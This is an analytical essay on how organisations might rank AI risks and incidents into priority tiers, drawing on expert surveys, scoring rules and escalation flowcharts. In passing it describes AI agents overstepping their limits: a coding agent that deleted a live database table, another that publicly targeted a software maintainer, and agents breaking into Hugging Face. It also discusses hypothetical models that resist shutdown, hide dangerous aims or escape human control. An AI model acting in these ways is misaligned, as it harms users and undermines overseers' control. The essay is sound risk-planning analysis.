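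Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. After each of the first two rounds, they saw how the others had answered and why.

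The table gives the average probability of level 5 for five of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
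| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching level 5. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. Each risk's average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

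In the study, 21.5% is the average probability that experts gave to a catastrophe, not the share who predicted one. The average would be about the same if every expert had said 21.5%, or if about a fifth had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out. The public website for the results, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, instead describes these figures as the percentage of experts who chose "Catastrophic".

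The results also can't show how likely the experts thought extinction was. With mitigations, they gave environmental harm from AI, such as the energy use of data centres, the same 12% chance of reaching level 5 as weapons and cyberattacks. That is less surprising if some experts were thinking of $100 billion in damage rather than the end of humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the examples in a level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

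Risks with similar average severity can differ widely in their chance of causing a catastrophe. False information scored 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, but the chance of a catastrophe was 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Averaging scores on a five-point scale gives the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" no more weight than the step from "negligible" to "minor", so a planner concerned with survival should look at the chance of the worst outcomes instead of the average.

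The figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to join such a panel. But the last round ended months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the experts could not consider that evidence. They disagreed most about the chance of the very worst outcomes, the part of the study that matters most to the survival test.

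### How probable a threat must be

An existential threat can be so unlikely that giving it priority over everything else would be absurd, but Parfit's reasoning makes it surprisingly hard to explain why. Bostrom calculates that if 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* compares a reduction of that size with preventing 10,000 deaths today. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the reduction is worth 10,000 times as much.

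Suppose an engineer suggests that a bug in an AI calendar assistant has a one in a trillion chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying that chance by 10<sup>16</sup> lives gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so the bug would rank equally with an incident that was certain to kill 10,000 people. The same arithmetic could put almost any fault in the highest tier.

One reply is that the risk of extinction from AI is not generally thought to be tiny. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put it at roughly 3% this century. A 3% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. If that estimate is anywhere near right, extinction from AI belongs among the top standing risks even if Parfit is wrong. The objection still applies to individual incidents and very specific scenarios, each of which may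 contribute only a tiny part of the total risk.

Someone who accepts Roberts's neutrality can dismiss the calendar bug more easily, because a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone alive amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. They would still take a one in 100,000 chance seriously, since it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. But this reasoning only works for people who give future generations little or no weight.

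People who do value future lives can reply instead that either choice has a tiny chance of leading to extinction. Bostrom points out that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect the risk of extinction, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. The same may be true of smaller emergencies. An engineer who leaves a hospital outage to investigate the calendar bug could make extinction more likely by some equally remote path. If nobody has evidence about which choice is safer for humanity, these remote possibilities give no reason to prioritize the bug.

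Very small probability estimates are also unreliable. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possible mistake raises the overall chance to about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Bostrom uses this point to warn against dismissing a risk because a calculation makes it look negligible. Ranking incidents by such calculations is also unwise, because nobody can reliably distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

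Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He describes it as a rule of thumb that can give way to other moral aims, and does not claim that a tiny chance of extinction must always come first. In his 2002 paper, any subjective probability is enough to make something a risk. The first atomic bomb test was an existential risk in this sense because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although this later proved physically impossible. But Bostrom also wrote that a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and people can do something about it. Any subjective probability is enough to put a danger on a list for investigation, but a place in the highest tier should require more.

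To place a risk in the highest tier, an organisation could require some evidence for each step of a pathway to extinction or permanent collapse, and a probability above a stated minimum. If the minimum were one in 10,000 over ten years, an extinction threat that just met it would amount to 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. That would justify a place in the tier on almost any view of how much future generations matter. Another organisation could reasonably set a higher or lower minimum.

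Dividing a risk into parts can also keep it below the minimum probability. Suppose the minimum is one in 10,000 and a planner lists twenty separate ways AI could cause extinction, giving each a one in 20,000 chance. Each would fall below the minimum, but together they would amount to about one in 1,000, ten times the minimum. The organisation should therefore apply the test to a broad category of risk first, and only then decide which pathways need the most work.

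### Harmless incidents that reveal a dangerous mechanism

Bostrom argues that people have to anticipate new threats before they cause harm, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. Minor incidents provide some of the little real evidence available for anticipating such threats. It is hard to decide when an incident that harmed nobody deserves the attention that organisations give to a disaster.

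Bostrom describes how Australian researchers accidentally created a lethal form of mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier. The researchers quickly published their work openly.

This laboratory accident was minor in terms of its victims, but it revealed a method that might one day help someone cause a catastrophe, and publication could not be undone. The urgent decision was whether to publish, and senior people should have reviewed it in advance. Once the paper was out, an emergency team could do little about the accident itself, though planners had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk from engineered viruses.

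One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues made a similar argument about an AI coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent was apparently following a step in its own plan, which conflicted with what its user wanted. The expert put the damage at perhaps thousands of dollars, but imagined the same thing happening to a US government agency's passenger records. The expert also imagined an AI system with access to a laboratory that, while trying to solve a human problem, creates a virus that leaks and kills humanity.

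The first of these extensions is much more convincing than the second. An agent could delete government records through the same behaviour if someone gave it access to them. To cause extinction, an agent would also need to control laboratory equipment, create an exceptionally lethal virus and get past every safeguard, and the virus would have to reach everyone on Earth. The deleted table is not evidence about any of these further steps. If a shared theme such as "an AI acted against its user's wishes" were enough to place an incident in the highest tier, many ordinary software failures would qualify.

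It helps to ask what kept the incident from being worse. If a control such as a backup or a permission check worked as designed, the incident is partly good news. If the agent lacked the skill or access to do more harm, the incident deserves more concern than its damage alone would justify, because the next model may not have that limitation.

The strength of the evidence also matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its models have a hidden tendency to resist shutdown. One of them then does something harmless but odd that is five times as likely in a model with the tendency as in one without it. Under Bayes' rule, the developer should raise its estimate to about 9%. If an ordinary bug would make a model without the tendency do the same thing just as often, the estimate should stay at 2%, however alarming the behaviour looks. These numbers are invented, but the example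 shows why it helps investigators to find out how often a safe model would behave this way.

A precursor can therefore change the priority of a standing risk without making the incident a top-tier emergency. If the database agent has stopped and no other copy is running, the deleted table doesn't need an overnight response. The finding should still reach the people who plan for loss of control, with enough authority and money to investigate it. The incident belongs in the highest tier only if the mechanism is still active and could plausibly cause far greater harm before anyone understands it, for example if the same model is about to get access to a laboratory.

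## Rules for combining the criteria

An incident can score high on one of the three tests and low on another. Nobody can recall a stolen model, but criminals may take months to do anything with it. A power cut harms people within seconds, but engineers can usually restore the supply. To place such cases, an organisation needs a combination rule, which turns the answers on several criteria into one tier. Five kinds of rule are common:

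- an incident must meet every test;
- any one test is enough;
- the organisation adds the scores and compares the total with a threshold;
- it multiplies the scores instead;
- one test comes first, and the others only decide the order among incidents that pass it.

### Four invented incidents

Suppose a company scores incidents from 1 to 5 on each test. A 5 for irreversibility means nobody could restore the earlier state, a 5 for speed means the harm arrives almost as soon as anyone detects the problem, and a 5 for survival means there is a credible route to extinction or permanent collapse. The scores below are invented.

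| Incident | Irreversibility | Speed | Survival | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Stolen model weights | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 45 |
| Slow loss of human control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Pathogen release | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 100 |

The same scores produce five different top tiers:

| Rule | Incidents in the highest tier |
|---|---|
| Every score at least 4 | Pathogen |
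| Any score of 5 | All four |
| Sum at least 11 | Weights, loss of control, pathogen |
| Product at least 40 | Weights, pathogen |
| Survival at least 4 | Loss of control, pathogen |

Requiring a high score on every test gives the smallest tier. OpenAI's five tests for tracked capabilities work this way, although the last can be met in either of two ways. The drawback is that a single low score excludes an incident, however high its other scores are. If a responder had given the pathogen a 3 for speed instead of a 4, the tier would be empty.

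Accepting any score of 5 has the opposite weakness, because a single overestimate can admit an incident. The outage qualifies on speed alone, although engineers can repair most of the damage and it threatens nobody's survival. Suppose a tenth of all incidents meet each test and the tests are independent. Out of 1,000 incidents, requiring all three tests would admit one, while requiring any one test would admit 271. The real gap would be somewhat narrower because the tests overlap. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so any incident that passes the survival test should also pass the irreversibility test.

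The overlap between irreversibility and survival also affects the sum, because the slow loss of control gets 10 of its 11 points from those two tests. A sum lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another, so the loss of control ties with the stolen weights. The company has in effect decided, probably without discussing it, that two points of speed count as much as two points of survival.

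Weights make such decisions explicit. If the company counts survival twice, the loss of control scores 16 and the stolen model 14. If it counts speed twice instead, the loss of control scores 12, below the regional outage at 13. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a comparison of methods for ranking software flaws, warns that the choice of weights is partly subjective and can change the ranking substantially. It recommends treating a weighted score as an aid in setting priorities, not as an objective measure of risk.

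A low score counts against an incident more when the scores are multiplied than when they are added. An incident that scores 1 on any test can reach at most 25, so a threshold of 40 excludes it. The slow loss of control is excluded for this reason, even though it has the highest possible score on the other two tests. A company that chose the product rule may not have intended a low speed score to exclude a threat to survival.

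Putting survival first avoids that result. The two incidents that pass are tied at 5, and the company can break the tie by speed, which puts the pathogen ahead. But the stolen weights, which score 3 for survival, could not enter the tier even if criminals were already using them to kill people. An organisation that adopts this rule needs a second way into the tier for disasters that humanity would survive. It also has to rely on survival, the test that responders find hardest to score during an incident.

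The threshold can matter as much as the rule. Raising the required sum from 11 to 12 would leave only the pathogen in the highest tier, and lowering the required product to 25 would admit the same three incidents as the original sum. An organisation should therefore test a rule and its threshold together on cases it already understands.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. A case scored 4 for speed is faster than one scored 2, but it may not be twice as fast, which is how multiplication treats it.

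Suppose the company keeps its five levels and all its judgements but numbers the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The stolen weights now score 16 × 4 × 4 and the loss of control scores 16 × 1 × 16, so they tie at 256. Under the old numbers, the stolen weights were well ahead, at 45 to 25. If the company then decides that each survival level is ten times as bad as the one below, and renumbers only the survival scale as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the stolen weights score 6,400 and the loss of control scores 160,000. The loss of control is now far ahead, although neither incident has changed.

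Sums have the same weakness. With the doubling numbers on all three tests, the stolen weights score 24 and the loss of control scores 33, so the two incidents no longer tie. The other three rules only compare each score with a cut-off, so renumbering the levels doesn't change their results as long as the company renumbers the cut-off too.

On some scales, adding the level numbers ranks risks more accurately than multiplying them. The financial thresholds in MIT FutureTech's severity scale, for example, rise about a hundredfold from one level to the next. If every step on two scales multiplies a quantity by the same factor, adding the levels ranks risks in the same order as multiplying the underlying quantities, while multiplying the levels can produce a different ranking.

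*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues in detail against risk matrices, a popular tool with related problems. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

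A hypothetical example shows how the last error happens. A company divides likelihood into five bands of 20 percentage points and losses into five bands of $20 million, then multiplies the band numbers. One fault has a 21% chance of costing $21 million. Both figures fall in the second band, so its score is 4. Another has a 19% chance of costing $59 million. It falls in the first band for likelihood and the third for losses, so its score is 3. The company would deal with the first fault before the second, although the expected loss is about $4.4 million for the first and $11.2 million for the second.

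Cox found that risk matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be less likely. Their rankings can then be worse than random. AI risks plausibly follow this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and the worst outcomes have never happened.

A risk matrix approximates expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. The product of irreversibility, speed and survival doesn't correspond to any real quantity, so more precise measurements would improve a risk matrix but wouldn't fix the product rule in the example above.

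Engineers have had the same argument about failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method of listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to fix. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

The risk priority number is the product of a fault's ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. A deadly fault with ratings of 10, 2 and 3 gets a 60, and so does a minor fault with ratings of 3, 4 and 5. A team that went by the number alone would have no reason to fix the deadly one first. The scale also looks finer than it is, because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook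 with a table that gives most emphasis to severity, then to occurrence, and then to detection.

### Tiers based on measured quantities

Multiplication is sound when the numbers are actual measurements. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would base tiers for AI systems on such measurements where they exist. It recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, and attaching specific safeguards to each tier in advance. In its example, society might accept an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the insignificant harm or a 5% chance of the serious one.

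They still sort the results into a matrix, so two very different risks could share a tier. But each category would correspond to a range of actual probabilities and harms, so a reader could check whether the boundaries make sense.

Caputo and colleagues expect this to work best for cyberattacks. Organisations already report many of them, and AI systems will probably cause small harms there before large ones, which gives analysts data to learn from. It works less well for loss of control, where possible outcomes vary so widely that severity is hard to estimate. For such risks, Caputo and colleagues suggest basing the tiers on scenarios. An incident would go in the top tier if a harmful scenario fully occurred, and in a lower tier if it only partly occurred. If even that is impossible, they would base the tiers on what a system can do.

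For threats to survival, an organisation would have to give its strongest response to an earlier stage of the scenario, because nobody could respond once it was complete.

### The case for rough rules

Defenders of simple scoring can accept most of these criticisms. Responders working at night have no time to estimate probabilities, and without a rough rule the decision often rests on one tired person's opinion. *National Cyber Incident Classification* (2025), a handbook from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), describes the benefit as a routine and consistent way to assess incidents in time to act on them. Two responders who record the same facts should assign the same tier, and their manager can later see which answer put an incident there.

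A scale without a rule does not bring those benefits. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, criticised the presidential directive behind the US scale for cyber incidents for providing levels from 0 to 5 but no standard method of ranking incidents on them.

Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is roughly right. A company that always multiplies its scores, for example, will consistently rank slow catastrophes low. In its handbook, OSCE recommends testing a scheme before launch and revising it regularly. In one of its examples, a fictional state asks operators of critical infrastructure to classify past events with the new system. OSCE also advises monitoring how many incidents go through the system, since thresholds can be so high that nobody can use it or so low that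 reports overwhelm it.

Rules can be fast and consistent without arithmetic. Security teams can rank software flaws with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that SSVC's developers wanted to improve on the numerical scores of an older system. An analyst answers a few questions, such as how much control the flaw gives an attacker and whether an attack could be automated, and the answers together determine a recommended action. In one version from CISA, the most urgent outcome is "Act", which calls for the attention of an organisation's leaders and a repair as soon as possible. Another version, described in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, sets repair deadlines ranging from the next scheduled upgrade to three days, and adds a check for signs of an intrusion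 in the most urgent cases.

A decision tree of this kind takes about as long to use as adding up scores. Its designers still have to make value judgements, but about recognisable combinations of facts, which are easier to discuss than whether a score of 4 for speed should offset a 2 for survival.

### The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System

The US government's National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) uses a weighted average. An agency first reports an incident's effects on services and information, an estimate of what recovery will take, and other details, such as when the activity was first detected and how many systems and users it affected. Under CISA's 2017 notification guidelines, the agency has an hour to make this first report and can give best estimates where the facts aren't yet clear.

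CISA's analysts then assess eight attributes:

- functional impact, which is the effect on services;
- information impact, which covers lost, stolen or corrupted data;
- recoverability;
- observed activity, or what the attacker is doing;
- the location of that activity in the network, from the outer edge to the systems that keep people safe;
- the type of attacker;
- cross-sector dependency, a weighting factor that comes from analysis across sectors of the economy;
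- potential impact, which is the national effect if the organisation's services failed completely.

The system multiplies each answer's score by the weight of its attribute and adds the results to give a number from 0 to 100. That number determines the incident's priority level. The two lowest levels are baselines for negligible or minor incidents, followed by Low, Medium, High, Severe and Emergency.

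NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* shows outsiders the method, but they can't use it to reproduce a rating by NCCIC, the government centre that ran the system. The demo describes its example values as notional and different from the centre's own, and it recommends that other organisations change them to suit their needs. A hospital and a power company can therefore use the same method with different weights, but they could then give the same incident different scores.

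The top level, Emergency, covers an imminent threat to any one of three things: wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or the lives of people in the United States. The threat must be imminent, but none of the eight attributes directly measures how much time is left. The definition does not mention human survival or specify how many lives must be in danger.

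Recoverability accounts for irreversibility and has four grades. In the first two, responders can predict the recovery time, either with the resources they have or with additional ones. In the third, they can't predict it and need outside help. In the fourth, recovery is impossible. CISA's example of the fourth is the public posting of stolen sensitive data, which closely resembles a leak of model weights.

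Averaging the scores limits how much the difficulty of recovery can affect the total. Suppose all eight attributes had equal weight and an incident scored 40 on seven of them. If recovery were easy and scored 0, the total would be 35. If recovery were impossible and scored 100, the total would be 47.5, only 12.5 points higher. With these invented weights, a maximum score on one attribute could never bring an incident near the top by itself.

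Any one of three threats, by contrast, is enough to meet the definition of Emergency. An incident that endangered lives but scored modestly on most attributes could meet that definition and still receive a middling overall score. Whether that happens depends on the real weights. An organisation that copies the design could prevent it by letting responders override the score when an incident plainly meets the top level's description.

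The most important change in the response may also come below the top level. When an incident reaches High, two levels below Emergency, CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, which the agency must report to Congress within seven days.

### An escalation flowchart for AI incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses gates instead of an average. Its flowchart applies eight criteria to determine whether an AI incident needs an international response. Each incident is classed as "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (information or support would help) or "discard". The same design would also work for a company deciding whether to wake its executives.

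An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. **Causation.** If AI was not a causal factor, the assessor discards the incident. The answer can include a level of confidence.
2. **Scope.** The assessor discards incidents that existing rules exclude, such as some military ones.
3. **Immediate triggers.** The assessor escalates at once if a model has helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone has stolen a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control of a system. Nobody has to show that harm has occurred.
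4. **Clustering.** If the incident shares a root cause with others within a set period, the assessor treats them as one.
5. **Severity.** The assessor identifies the kind of harm and checks whether it has reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic).
6. **Spread.** The assessor considers whether containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. **Irreversible harm.** The assessor considers whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
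8. **Near misses.** If a narrowly averted incident reveals a weakness that other systems or countries share, it leads to an alert.

An incident leads to escalation if it meets the severity threshold and needs cross-border containment. An incident that has cross-border relevance but doesn't meet the severity threshold leads to an alert.

The immediate triggers follow the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, which require countries to report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify such a trigger when three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. The first two are close to the speed and irreversibility tests. Planners should therefore list a trigger only if it meets every condition, so that responders can assign the highest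 tier when any one trigger on the list occurs. This keeps the list short and quick to check.

The rules would treat the four invented incidents differently. The stolen weights would set off a trigger immediately, and so would the pathogen if a model had helped someone make it. The regional outage would pass the severity gate only if it caused severe harm. The slow loss of control would qualify immediately only if someone could identify a moment when a developer lost control of a system, and a gradual change may have no such moment.

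Speed has little influence on the result outside the trigger conditions. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and made the speed of spread part of the sixth, reasoning that it affects urgency but doesn't determine whether to escalate. They left out detection delay because it is a property of the monitoring, not of the incident. Both choices make more sense for deciding whether to involve other governments than for deciding what a response team should do first.

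Irreversibility has its own criterion, which covers four kinds of recovery: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical system and restoring society. But its effect on the outcome is unclear. The paper's summary of the escalation rule mentions only the immediate triggers and the combination of severity and spread. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the work, Gomez and Machado describe irreversibility as a check for incidents below the severity threshold but don't state which outcome follows. There is no separate survival test, and levels 4 and 5 lead to the same outcome.

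### How the flowchart performed

Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten incidents. For each one, they considered whether it would have led to escalation, at which gate, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by state-sponsored hackers using Claude Code; non-consensual sexual images made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda websites that contaminated AI training data |
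| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military AI targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The near-miss gate is for cases like the database. Researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

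Gomez and colleagues conclude that the flowchart worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played an identifiable part. Their example is the espionage case, which they say set off an immediate trigger. It is unclear which trigger they mean, since the paper's list doesn't include cyberattacks.

The results for gradual harm are harder to accept. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the sexual images an hour, and a single image might rate only 2 or 3. According to the paper, clustering the images let the incident pass the severity gate, and the psychological harm passed in the same way. Yet the paper also reports that neither incident reached level 4 in any category of harm when the team applied the scale's descriptions. Both had level 3 ratings in several categories, and the flowchart has no way to combine them, so by its own rule both should have failed the gate. The assessors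 may well have been right that the harm was severe, but if so, the result came from their judgement rather than the written criteria.

When a single criterion is rated in several categories of harm, those ratings also have to be combined. Using only the highest rating ignores harm that is moderate in several categories at once. Adding the ratings would include that harm, but has the same problems as adding any ordinal scores. A scheme could instead state that, for example, level 3 in three or more categories counts as level 4. This is a judgement that people can debate and test on past cases.

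The ricin plot shows a problem with the order of the gates. Investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved, so the incident failed at the first gate and never reached the trigger for chemical and biological weapons. Discarding the case may have been correct, since the accused already knew some toxicology. But for the triggers to work before the facts are certain, the first gate would need to admit incidents in which AI involvement is only suspected, at least when the potential harm is extreme.

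Ten cases are too few to establish how often the flowchart gives the right answer. Its designers also chose the cases and applied the criteria themselves, and there are no independent assessments to compare with theirs. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might judge differently, and they propose exercises with a wider range of participants.

### What the test revealed about other rules

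Gomez and colleagues found four weaknesses in existing rules for AI incidents, including the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most capable models. One is that they usually require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief does next, so this requirement can delay a report until it is too late to prevent the harm.

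The rules also apply to each incident separately. EU rules for financial firms are better on this point because they require firms to combine related computer failures with the same root cause.

Some thresholds are difficult to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether an incident infringed fundamental rights, which is one of the AI Act's conditions. Numerical thresholds are clearer but can leave large gaps. SB 53's thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage, so a data breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. The EU's financial rules use several thresholds for less severe harm, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

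The fourth weakness, which the flowchart shares, is that the rules are written for incidents with a beginning and an end. Some harms continue at a low level across a large population. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions, which differ from standing risks because the harm is already occurring. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a harm like this always meets the criteria, it stays in the top tier permanently and the label becomes meaningless, but if it never meets them, nobody escalates it.

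One proposed approach comes from finance, where banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could similarly escalate when the number of users at risk rises abnormally. It would first need an agreed definition of the harm, continuous monitoring and enough data to establish a normal level. Companies currently define and publish such figures in different ways, so each would in effect choose its own baseline. A developer that started from 500,000 users and tolerated a 10% rise would escalate at 550,000, but would never escalate if the number stayed at 500,000. Someone therefore has to decide separately whether the starting level is acceptable.

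## Risks on which the criteria disagree

An engineered pandemic could meet the criteria for irreversibility, speed and survival, but many AI risks meet one criterion and fail another. The table lists verdicts for five of these risks.

| Risk | Irreversibility | Speed | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-driven cyber outage | Mostly fails, because engineers can restore most systems | Passes | Fails |
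| Gradual loss of human influence | May pass | Fails, because it takes years or decades | May pass, as a permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
| AI-enabled concentration of power | May pass | Passes for a coup, fails for a slow accumulation | May pass if nobody could ever end it |
| Mass manipulation | Disputed | Passes just before a vote, fails for a slow loss of trust | Fails unless it leads to another catastrophe |
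| A model that hides dangerous aims | Depends on what the model does | No verdict, because nobody has detected a problem | May pass |

### A fast outage that engineers can repair

If attackers used an AI system to shut down a country's hospitals, payment networks and power companies in one morning, the harm would be immediate and would grow with every hour of delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warns that more capable models can enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an outage that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would count as severe. It would also meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, even if engineers repaired everything within a week.

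The argument against placing cyberattacks in the highest tier is that people can recover from them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that people do not typically regard cyberattacks as catastrophic. Its historical example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The attack may have set back Iran's nuclear programme, but a country can replace centrifuges. If planners rank every repairable outage alongside threats to survival, they will use much of their reserve on faults that ordinary repair teams can handle.

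Whether people can repair an outage in time depends partly on its size. Suppose a country has 50 specialist teams, and each needs three days to rebuild one hospital's systems. If attackers hit 50 hospitals, all will be working again within three days. If they hit 1,000, the last hospitals will wait 60 days, although the damage to each one is the same.

A cyberattack can also disable the defences against other risks. OpenAI warns that a model able both to carry out long attacks without human direction and to get past technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all its other risks. Even a short attack of that kind could leave the company unable to detect something worse.

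A live outage belongs in the highest tier while it is spreading or endangering many lives. Among standing risks, an attack has a good case for inclusion if it would overwhelm a country's repair teams or disable an AI developer's monitoring, but most other outages do not.

### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice. It can also weaken implicit ones. For example, a government that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to listen to them. If AI systems do most of that work, the government has less reason to listen, even if elections continue.

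Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In the sudden version, a single AI system becomes superintelligent, makes biological weapons and drones, and kills everyone. In the gradual version, companies replace workers with AI until people lose their autonomy and can't afford basic necessities. This outcome results from interactions among many people and AI systems, and nobody intends it.

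These pathways call for different responses. Preventing a sudden takeover mainly requires acting early, such as by halting development when a model comes close to automating dangerous amounts of AI research. The gradual pathway begins with generally useful AI, which most people want, so Chin places most of the work later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Much of the response that the highest tier triggers would be useless against a gradual loss of influence, because an emergency team that can stop a training run can't stop thousands of companies from replacing their staff.

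A gradual change can still end in a sudden crisis. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US stocks. The shift to automated trading had taken years, but prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash supports the claim that slow changes can make a system fragile, but because the market recovered so quickly, it doesn't support the claim that the damage is permanent.

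The case for placing loss of human control in the highest tier depends on permanence and late detection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have already ceded authority. In that case, there would be no lead time left, even if the process had taken years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios assume technology will progress unhindered, which is highly unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. For example, voters can demand new laws, and customers can refuse to deal with a machine.

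Even a severe loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki rate effective human influence from 0 to 1, and a low value describes only the situation when the assessment is made. A country could fall to 0.2 after handing most decisions to AI systems, then return to 0.8 when a new government took those decisions back.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why that recovery might fail. It projects a world around 2049 in which the economy, politics and culture deteriorate together, so none of them can correct the others. This projection explains how a society could lose the ability to recover, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

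Researchers can already study a small part of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how the first could lead to the second. If teams of people and AI systems produce work that departs from human values, and these teams outcompete people working alone, more of the economy and culture could drift away from those values.

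Gradual loss of influence could be harmful enough to justify serious preparation, but hardly any single step in it would justify an emergency response. The case for placing it in the highest tier is therefore much stronger if it is treated as a standing risk than as a live incident.

### Concentration of power

AI could also leave people in control of society but give most of that control to a few of them. Sienicki and Sienicki's scale does not specify how influence is distributed, so a dictatorship and a democracy could in principle get the same score. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered concentration of power nearly as likely to become catastrophic as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

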